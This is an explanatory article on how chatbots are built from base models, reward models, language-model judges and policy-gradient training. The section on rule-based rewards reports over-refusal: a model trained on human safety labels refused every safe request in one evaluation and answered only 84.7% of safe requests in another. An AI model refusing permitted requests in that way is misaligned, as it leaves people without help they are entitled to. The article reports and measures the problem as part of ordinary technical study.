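# Policy models and reward models in a deployed chatbot

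## Which model answers when someone talks to a chatbot?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and continues it. Developers first train the network to predict text from the web, books and code. They then train it further to reply to people instead of continuing what they typed. Other networks help in this second phase by scoring draft answers, and some products also run networks that check answers after the chatbot is released. *Judge* is a convenient word for any learned component that scores an answer or gives it a yes or no.

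In the standard design, one network writes the reply. It is the original text predictor with its internal numbers changed. Because several models are involved, people often mistakenly picture a sequence in which a base model drafts the reply, a "policy model" improves it, and a reward model approves the result.

### The base model continues text

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training changes these parameters, and they stay fixed when the model runs.

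*Pretraining* is the first and largest round of training. The network processes text, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The result is the *base model*.

A base model's response to a prompt can look odd. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, Lambert (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline under a gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and some calendar facts about 2009. Lambert gives the same prompt to Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by training Llama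 3.1 further. It replies in two sentences that Bush was president and that he served two terms, from January 2001 to January 2009. Both models produce the right name, but only Tülu 3 treats the prompt as a question to answer, after which it can stop.

A base model may continue a question instead of answering it. Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, point out that a user who enters a multiple-choice question may get back more multiple-choice questions, because such questions come in collections in the training text. Fortune (2022) gave a similar example with GPT-3, in which a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well produce a run of similar requests. *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT* (2023) describes a workaround for physics teachers,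 which is to write the question into a script for two speakers so that the most likely continuation is the second speaker's answer. Base models have become more flexible since developers began adding more varied training towards the end of pretraining, but pretraining still trains them to continue text.

### Three stages turn it into a chatbot

The classic method for the further training is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with GPT-3 and a team of about 40 contractors.

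In the first stage, the contractors wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to sample prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompts and their answers. This is called *supervised fine-tuning*. The algorithm still raises the probability of the next token, as in pretraining, but every example is now a request followed by a suitable reply. After this stage the model answers questions, but the quality of its answers varies.

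The second stage trains a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt together with an answer and returns a score. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The team took a supervised model and replaced its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the network to give the preferred answer in any pair the higher score. The reward model cannot write a reply because it no longer has the layer that produces token probabilities. It had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion in the largest model it helped to train.

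In the third stage, the supervised model answered about 31,000 further prompts for which no human had written or ranked answers. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the writing model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The team also subtracted a *KL penalty* from the reward to keep the writing model from drifting into strange text that scores well. This penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the *reference model*, a frozen earlier copy. The second and third stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*.

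Training recipes have become more complex since then, but they still produce a single model that writes the replies. Lambert reports in *Training Overview* that leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training, often with a large share of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. Some developers first train a set of specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then train one student model to reproduce what the specialists do.

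### The policy is a trained copy of the base model

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the rule by which an agent acts: for each situation, a probability for each possible action. When a chatbot replies to a prompt, the situation is the prompt $x$ and the action is the whole answer $y$. A language model already supplies the rule, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

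$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $T$ for the number of tokens in the answer, and $\pi$ is the usual symbol for a policy. If a model gives "George" a probability of 0.6, then "W." 0.5, then "Bush" 0.9, the three-token answer has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. The policy is the language model itself, with no added component. The model is called the *policy* while reinforcement learning is changing it, and the *tuned model* is the policy as released, after all the training that follows pretraining.

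Ouyang and colleagues write that GPT-3 and InstructGPT have the same architecture and differ only in InstructGPT's extra training on human data. Lambert contrasts RLHF, where the policy starts as a pretrained language model, with older reinforcement learning, where it starts from random parameters. The extra training was also small, at least in 2022, when OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* put it at less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining.

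Tuning leaves the base model unchanged. Developers save a model's parameters in files called a checkpoint, and each stage of training reads one checkpoint and writes another. This chain is public for Tülu 3. The download page for the finished model, Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B*, lists a DPO checkpoint as its parent, and the page for that checkpoint, Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B DPO*, lists a supervised checkpoint as its own parent. (DPO, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy directly from pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate reward model.) For the smaller Tülu 3 models, the same pages list Meta's base models as separate releases, which people can still download and run. The tuned model was built from a copy of the base model's parameters and receives nothing more from the base model while it generates a reply.

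### What is in the released product

When someone talks to a chatbot, the tuned model answers. Lambert says the model produced by the reinforcement learning stage is often the final one that users get. The reward model is a training tool and usually isn't deployed.

The policy model and the reward model can come from different developers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, trains no reward model of its own. In its RLHF stage, the policy writes answers to 75,815 prompts, and an existing public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, supplies every reward. The prompts come from a dataset that also contains human preference labels, but the RLHF run does not use them.

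Deployed chatbots often include a different kind of evaluator, a *classifier*, which estimates the probability that a text falls into some category, such as unsafe. A *threshold* turns the estimate into a yes or a no. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the system would block an answer that the classifier scores at 0.93 and allow one at 0.4. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT mentions both a reward model that served as the target for training and content filters that detect unsafe completions in the running service. It is harder to establish how much checking today's closed products do, because the companies do not publish complete designs.

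### Where the picture of a second model comes from

Some of the confusion comes from the literature. Kucharavy and colleagues describe InstructGPT's demonstrations and rankings correctly, but then write that the rankings train a "censor" model "used to guide text generation and further fine-tune the model". The reward model is used for fine-tuning, but the phrase also implies that it works alongside the policy model when someone uses the chatbot. None of the three steps that Ouyang and colleagues set out includes this.

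Kucharavy and colleagues seem to have mistaken the reward model for the guide in a separate technique, which their survey calls guided sampling. In guided sampling, "critic" models inspect a text as it appears and force the generator to back up and try again when the text turns undesirable. They state that OpenAI combined fine-tuning with guided sampling, and cite work by Krause and colleagues as one of the technique's best-known examples. Ouyang and colleagues cite Krause too, but in their review of other people's methods, as research on steering one language model with a second. Kucharavy and colleagues were writing in early 2023, with few published details of ChatGPT to go on.

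The terms "policy model" and "reward model" also cause confusion, because they sound like two parts that ship together. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage did run four networks side by side: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model, and a network that estimated how much reward to expect. A reader can easily mistake a diagram of that stage for a diagram of the product. Mechanical comparisons add to the confusion. The paper for physics teachers likens GPT to an engine and ChatGPT to the vehicle, which suggests an unchanged engine with a body built around it, although the same passage explains that people's rankings were used to fine-tune the model itself.

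Some systems do check answers before the user sees them, and they can use a reward model to do it. In *best-of-n*, the tuned model writes several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) presents this as an alternative or addition to reinforcement learning. Kucharavy and colleagues also supposed that ChatGPT used critic models to intercept harmful prompts. That was a reasonable guess, but such a check happens during use and is separate from the reward model's job in training.

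### A judgement can reach the parameters or only the output

Developers can use a trained reward model either to train the policy or for best-of-n, according to the outline of RLHF in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025). The score is the same number in both cases. In training, an algorithm uses it to change the policy's parameters. When the chatbot is in use, the score determines what happens to one answer, and the parameters stay the same. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, makes the same division and adds a variant of the second case, in which the system uses the score to revise an answer after writing it.

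| Component | When it acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Before the further training, as its starting point | Nothing; developers train a copy |
| Reward model, usual role | During training | The policy's parameters |
| Reference model | During training | How far the policy's parameters move |
| Tuned model | During use | The text of the answer |
| Reward model in best-of-n | During use | Which of several answers the user sees |
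| Classifier | During use | Whether a prompt or an answer gets through |

*Tiny Reward Models* (2025) treats running a large reward model in RLHF as a one-time expense, which the developer recovers over all the later uses of the tuned model. When a reward model instead steers generation, the expense grows with every candidate answer it has to evaluate.

A developer can delete the reward model after training without changing how the tuned model writes, because the effect of the reward model's scores is already in the tuned model's parameters. A classifier that blocks answers acts while the chatbot is in use. If the developer switches it off, users immediately start seeing the kinds of answers it had been blocking, because the tuned model was writing them all along.

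## How do yes-or-no judgements become a reward model?

A person who compares two answers indicates only which one they prefer. A reward model has to give a numerical score to any answer to any prompt, including prompts that nobody has judged. To build one from these comparisons, developers make a small change to a language model and use a statistical formula from 1952.

### Replacing the layer that produces words

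A language model computes a long list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, at each token of the text it processes. Its final layer normally turns that list into one number for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, that meant 50,257 numbers at each position. Developers replace this layer to make a reward model.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, made the replacement in a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters. They started from a language model because a judge of text has to understand language. The new layer multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

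$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $h$ the hidden state, $w$ the list of weights and $r$ the score. According to the RLHF Book, developers usually take $h$ from the last token. The model works from left to right, so only that position reflects the whole answer. The weights start at random, so the first scores are meaningless. Training then adjusts both the weights and the network that produces $h$.

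### Why people compare answers

Early on, Ziegler and colleagues tried asking people for an absolute score, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. So the researchers showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best, which also spread the effort of reading the prompt over several answers. For simple matters of style, such as continuing a passage in a cheerful tone, 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's about 86% of the time.

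Most later work breaks such choices and rankings down into pairs.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. It assumes that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$, a positive number, and that the chance of a judge choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A network's output can be negative, so reward models use $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

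$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The sigmoid function, $\sigma$, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The odds of $i$ winning are $e^{r_i - r_j}$ to 1, so the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds. Equal scores give $i$ a predicted 50% chance of winning. If $i$ scores 1 higher than $j$, its predicted odds are 2.7 to 1, or 73%, and if it scores 3 higher, its predicted chance is 95%.

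Training looks for parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice the algorithm minimises a *loss*, a number that is high when the prediction was bad:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The person chose answer $y_w$ and passed over $y_l$, and the logarithm is the natural one.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27. If the person chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the person chooses B, the loss is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$. The algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The push on the score difference equals the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the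 second, so choices that the model already predicts well hardly change it.

This is also how yes-or-no votes produce a graded score. If 100 people compare A and B and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest when the score difference is $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. If 99 choose A, the best difference is 4.6. Usually only one person sees a given pair, so the network has to pool what it learns from many similar pairs. If people choose the shorter of two correct answers somewhat more often than the longer one across thousands of questions, short correct answers end up with slightly higher scores.

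The loss depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score would not change the loss. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and developers have to fix the zero point separately. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

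Rankings must first be split into pairs. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. The same answer kept appearing in different pairs, so the model learned the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses, which also took less computation because the network ran only once per answer.

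### Training on one answer at a time

Some judgements concern a single answer, such as whether a solution is right or wrong, whether a reply is safe or unsafe, or whether a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The usual loss for these judgements is *binary cross-entropy*. The network's score $r$ becomes a probability of "yes", $\sigma(r)$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(r)$ if the label is yes and $-\log(1 - \sigma(r))$ if it is no. For example, a score of 1.2 gives a predicted probability of 77%, so the loss is 0.26 if the label is yes and 1.46 if it is no.

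The formula is the Bradley-Terry loss with the second answer's score fixed at zero. A score of zero now means an even chance of a yes. A product can sensibly set a threshold on the probability of a yes, but not on a Bradley-Terry score, because a score of 1.2 might belong to an excellent answer or to the better of two terrible ones.

The RLHF Book calls a model that learns from right-or-wrong labels an *outcome reward model*. Such models date back to work on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Those early versions estimated the probability of success after every token of a solution, and training moved all these estimates towards the same final label. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning therefore counts as correct at every token. *Process reward models* address this by learning from a separate label for each step of the reasoning, so someone or something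 has to judge every step.

### What a label leaves out

A pairwise label records which answer was better but not whether either was good, while a yes-or-no label on a single answer can't rank two acceptable answers. Neither records how strong the judgement was. Labellers often rate answers on a scale, but the RLHF Book says the common practice is to reduce the ratings to a winner and a loser. Meta kept some of this information for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the score difference inside the loss. If a person rated one answer 5 and the other 2, the margin could be 3. If the reward model scored those answers 1.2 and 0.2, the margin would raise the loss from 0.31 to 2.13, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing smaller gains from it at larger scale.

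The label also doesn't record the reasons for a choice. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes labellers who ranked replies to people at risk of self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help a person in another country. The label alone doesn't show whether a labeller preferred a reply for its phone number or its kind tone. A network can learn the difference only if other pairs separate the two.

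Even when every label is correct, missing examples can do as much damage as wrong labels would. In the same project, OpenAI's first training run on human safety data produced a model that refused every safe request in the evaluation, because the comparison data contained too few cases in which a refusal of a harmless request ranked low.

The labels also lose information about how much people disagree. If one person labels each pair, a question on which people would split 51 to 49 looks the same in the data as one on which they would split 99 to 1. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* reports that a trained reward model contradicted the human label on about 25% of its own training pairs. The paper discards these pairs as noise. Some were presumably mistakes by the labeller or the model, but others may have been close calls on which a second person would have chosen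 differently.

### How well InstructGPT's judge predicted people

InstructGPT is now mainly of historical interest, but it is unusually well documented. Its reward model learned from rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues kept this model at 6 billion parameters because that saved computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter version could be unstable.

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To test the reward model, the team split the labellers into five groups, trained a model on the choices of four groups and used it to predict the choices of the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The models correctly predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out labellers 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

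The small drop suggests that the reward model had mostly learned preferences the labellers shared, and only a little that was specific to individuals. But the labellers left out were contractors on the same project who had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group. They also recruited a second set of labellers, who took no screening test and contributed no training data. These labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the first set did.

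When labellers agree with each other only 73% of the time, there is a limit to how accurate any reward model can look. The model scores one of the two answers higher, so it counts as wrong for every labeller who chose the other. The limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If labellers choose independently and the majority is about 84% on every pair, two of them will agree 72.6% of the time, and a perfect reward model, which always scores the majority's choice higher, would be 84% accurate. If labellers are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree about 72.6% of the time, but a perfect model would be only 73% accurate. InstructGPT's reward model could therefore have been close to perfect or about 11 percentage points short, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

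The judge predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have. This is a respectable result but a weak guarantee of quality. When people split evenly on a question, the loss correctly draws the two scores together. But if labellers agree for a bad reason, as with the hotline number, high agreement makes the judge more confident in the error.

The reward model learns from the labellers, who may also disagree with the people who hired them. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

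### Language models as the voters

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and they go out of date when a developer changes its policy model. Developers now often get the verdicts from another language model.

The best-known method of this kind is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A language model chooses between answers using a principle from a written list, called the constitution. The reward model learns from these choices as it would from a person's, and it is also trained on human data. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the meaning of "harmful" up to the language model. Their own method, *rule-based rewards*, breaks the policy into much smaller questions.

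First, researchers write *propositions*, which are true-or-false statements about an answer. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's morals, or that it complies with the request. A language model acting as grader reads the prompt, the answer and a proposition, and has instructions to output only "yes" or "no". The system records the probability of "yes" for each proposition. It then multiplies each probability $\phi_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the total to the score from an ordinary reward model:

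$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

In an invented example, a reward model trained only on helpfulness gives 1.2 to an answer that fulfils a dangerous request and 0.2 to a polite refusal. The weight for "complies" is −2 and the weight for "contains a short apology" is 1. If the grader gives the first answer a 95% chance of complying and no chance of apologising, its total falls to −0.7. If the grader gives the refusal a 90% chance of apologising and no chance of complying, its total rises to 1.1, so the refusal now scores higher than the dangerous answer.

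In their main experiments, Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to data instead of choosing them by hand. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they generated four answers with a known order of quality. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one answer with the forbidden content. They used a *hinge loss*, which penalises any pair in which the better answer's score leads by less than 1 and, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, is zero for larger leads. There are only around 20 weights for each type of request, so the fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

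The researchers still labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to refine the grader's instructions. The grader's average accuracy on the propositions rose with its size, from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

In a blind comparison by human raters, a chatbot trained on human safety labels produced no disallowed content but answered only 84.7% of safe requests. A chatbot trained with rule-based rewards avoided disallowed content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of safe requests. The raters were members of the research team, and the human-labelled data had already needed one round of repairs, so the comparison is better evidence that the method is promising than that human labels are weak. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4. It also says that rules are harder to apply to subjective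 tasks, such as judging the quality of an essay, and that a biased grader could pass its bias on.

Judging rule by rule was not new. Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, used human verdicts on individual rules.

### Judges that answer in words

The grader in that system keeps its original final layer and produces words. This gives developers several ways of getting a score out of it. The most obvious is to ask for a number, but it works badly. When the researchers behind *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) asked Llama 3 70B to rate answers between 0 and 1, it mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1. They got finer scores by asking whether the answer followed a rule and reading the model's raw outputs, $z$, for the words "Yes" and "No":

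$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with two words in place of two answers. It works poorly when the question makes no sense, for instance when a rule about animal protection is applied to a conversation about cybercrime. The researchers therefore allowed replies other than "Yes" and "No", so that an irrelevant rule lowered the probability of both.

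Other judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. The RLHF Book reprints a well-known prompt for this from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The prompt tells the model to compare two answers, explain briefly, and then finish with A, B or a tie. It also tells the model not to let the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants affect its verdict.

Reasoning takes extra computation, because the judge has to generate every word of it. *BaseReward* (2025) presents a judge that outputs a single number for tasks that combine text and images. The judge runs much faster than two rivals that write a critique first, and it improved on the previous best results on two of three benchmarks. At least on those tests, a good verdict evidently doesn't require a written critique.

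Developers can also give the judge a *rubric*, a list of scoring criteria. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gave its grader written guidelines for scoring both a model's reasoning and its final answer, and the grader's scores moved closer to those of human annotators. But the rubric itself can be flawed. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) classifies the errors that rubric-guided judges make on a standard benchmark, and most of its categories are ways for a rubric to fail. Even a grader that follows its rubric exactly will misjudge answers if the rubric omits an important criterion.

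### Programs that check the answer

Some tasks don't need a learned judge. A program can compare the last line of a maths solution with the known answer, or run code against a set of tests. Developers can use the result, a 1 or a 0, directly as the reward in training. They can also use it as a label to train an outcome reward model, which then estimates correctness on problems that have no answer key.

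The verdict comes from a fixed procedure, so there are no labellers to disagree and no preferences to estimate, but the procedure can still make mistakes. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked every maths item by hand because software often fails to extract the final answer correctly from a longer solution. A checker for final answers also gives full marks to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Fixed procedures are also limited to what a program can test. A program can check whether a reply avoids the letter "u", an example from the benchmark, but not whether a message of condolence is tactful.

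### How accurate reward models are

RewardBench 2, a common test of judges, contains 1,865 prompts, most from real conversations with chatbots. In five of its six categories, the judge sees one good answer and three bad ones and must give the good one the highest score, so guessing would get 25%. The sixth, "ties", covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There the judge should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

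Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models, and the best averaged 84.1%. These are some of the leading results:

| Judge | Type | Average | Facts | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Staying on topic | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Single number | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Language model as judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
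| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Single number | 78.4 | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The top judge has only 8 billion parameters but scored higher than much larger general-purpose models. The public reward model behind Rufus-Air, in the fourth row, picked the right answer only half the time when the prompt contained a precise instruction. The scores date from mid-2025, and judges built on later models may well do better.

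The difference between 84% and InstructGPT's 72% doesn't measure progress, because the two scores come from different tasks. InstructGPT's judge predicted which of two answers a particular person would prefer, and people disagreed about that. The items in RewardBench 2 have answers that its makers could establish as right or wrong, so in principle a judge could score 100%. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether a judge can still find the better answer when length, formatting and style favour the worse one, while JudgeBench concentrates on facts and logic.

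A reward model's benchmark score is a better guide to how well it chooses between answers than to how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues first tested best-of-n, in which one model wrote 16 answers to each question and each of 113 reward models chose one. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. The relationship was much weaker when the researchers used 17 reward models to train policies. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality.

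The model that the reward model was built on mattered more. The policy in these experiments was Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave markedly worse results, even when they had high benchmark scores. This happened even though Tülu and Llama Instruct descend from the same base model. The researchers advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

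### What a judge inherits from its starting model

A reward model starts with everything its parent network learned from text, and some of that helps. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at maths, judged maths better than Llama-based reward models ten times their size.

A reward model can also inherit leanings from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had the models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study found that one developer's Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the same developer's Llama-based model, trained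 on the same preference data, gave them to variants of "Freedom".

The pattern held across 27 positively worded versions of such questions. The Llama-based judges ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based judges did, while the Gemma-based judges ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard and, as expected, reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The original Llama and Gemma models, including the base models before any further training, showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

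To rule out other causes, the researchers trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and stopped closing about a third of the way through. With roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, the gap between Llama and Gemma became small. That is about three times as many comparisons as InstructGPT had prompts, though InstructGPT's rankings yielded several pairs each. For reward models built on Qwen, 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap with either of the others.

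The likely reason is that the loss constrains the scores only through the pairs that people judged, and few of those pairs compare love with freedom. For comparisons the labels don't cover, the scores depend on what was already in the network. The study looked mostly at one-word replies and trained models of only 2 to 3 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish how far such leanings affect the long answers that people get from chatbots. But it is evidence that a reward model contains more than its labellers' preferences, since two developers could collect the same votes and end up with reward models that rank answers differently.

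## How does a judge's score change the model's parameters?

Reinforcement learning uses a judge's single score for a whole answer to adjust nearly all of the policy's parameters, which may number in the hundreds of billions. The policy writes an answer to a training prompt, and the judge scores it. The algorithm then subtracts a *baseline*, which is roughly the usual score for that prompt. It adjusts the parameters slightly to make the answer more probable if the difference is positive, or less probable if it is negative.

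### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the average score of the policy's answers. For one prompt $x$, that average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

where the sum runs over every possible answer $y$. The algorithm needs the *gradient* of $J$, written $\nabla_\theta J$, which lists how fast $J$ rises as each parameter increases. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the score of any given answer, so

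$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible answers. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, which means that $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

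Each term is now weighted by the probability of its answer, so the sum is an average (written $\mathbb{E}$) over the answers that the policy writes. This average is the *policy gradient*. A program can estimate it by sampling answers from the policy, multiplying each answer's score by the gradient of that answer's log-probability, and taking the mean. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm that uses the policy gradient, dates from 1992.

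The score appears in the formula only as a multiplier, so the algorithm doesn't have to calculate how the score would change if the answer changed slightly. This means the judge doesn't have to be differentiable. It can be a person pressing thumbs-up, a program running tests, or another company's reward model. Differentiating through the judge would also be awkward, because an answer consists of whole tokens, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". Only the policy has to be differentiable, and backpropagation computes its gradients, as it does in pretraining.

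For an answer with a score of 1, the update is the same as supervised fine-tuning would make if the answer were a demonstration. Policy-gradient training is therefore a lot like supervised training on the model's own answers, except that each answer has a weight, which can be negative.

The negative weights come from the baseline. Without one, a judge whose scores are all positive would push up every answer the policy happened to write, only some more than others. That works with enough samples, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 and the stronger pushes win, but it is noisy. With a baseline $b$, the update for one sampled answer is

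$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(r(x, y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step, and $r - b$ is the *advantage*. Subtracting $b$ leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled answer. This is because the average of $b\,\nabla \log \pi$ is $b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi$, which is zero since the probabilities always sum to 1.

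### An example with two answers

Suppose the policy can give only two answers, A and B. It has two adjustable numbers, the *logits* $z_A$ and $z_B$, and the probability of A is $e^{z_A} / (e^{z_A} + e^{z_B})$. Both logits start at 0, so each answer has a probability of 50%. The judge gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the baseline is 0.5.

If the policy generates A, the advantage is +0.5 and the gradient of A's log-probability is +0.5 for $z_A$ and −0.5 for $z_B$, so the update is +0.25 for $z_A$ and −0.25 for $z_B$. If the policy generates B, the advantage is −0.5 and the gradient of B's log-probability is −0.5 for $z_A$ and +0.5 for $z_B$, which gives the same update. The expected gradient is therefore the same too, and one step of size 1 leaves the logits 0.5 apart, which raises the probability of A to $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%.

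Without the baseline, writing A would raise its probability to 73%, and writing B would change nothing. The average gradient is the same, but the result of a single step now depends on whether the model happens to write A or B. The baseline removes all of this noise in this example, but only some of it in real training.

The expected gradient on $z_A$ is the product of the two probabilities and the difference between the two rewards. At 50% each, that is 0.25. If A starts at 1%, it is only 0.0099, so training strengthens this good answer about 25 times more slowly at first. Training does not directly strengthen an answer that the policy never writes. This is one reason to do supervised fine-tuning first, and Lambert says that RLHF needs a strong starting point to be effective.

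A real network computes its logits from its parameters, so backpropagation uses the desired change in the logits to calculate how to adjust the parameters in every layer. The network uses the same parameters to answer other prompts, so a step that improves the answer to one question will also change the answers to many others, for better or worse.

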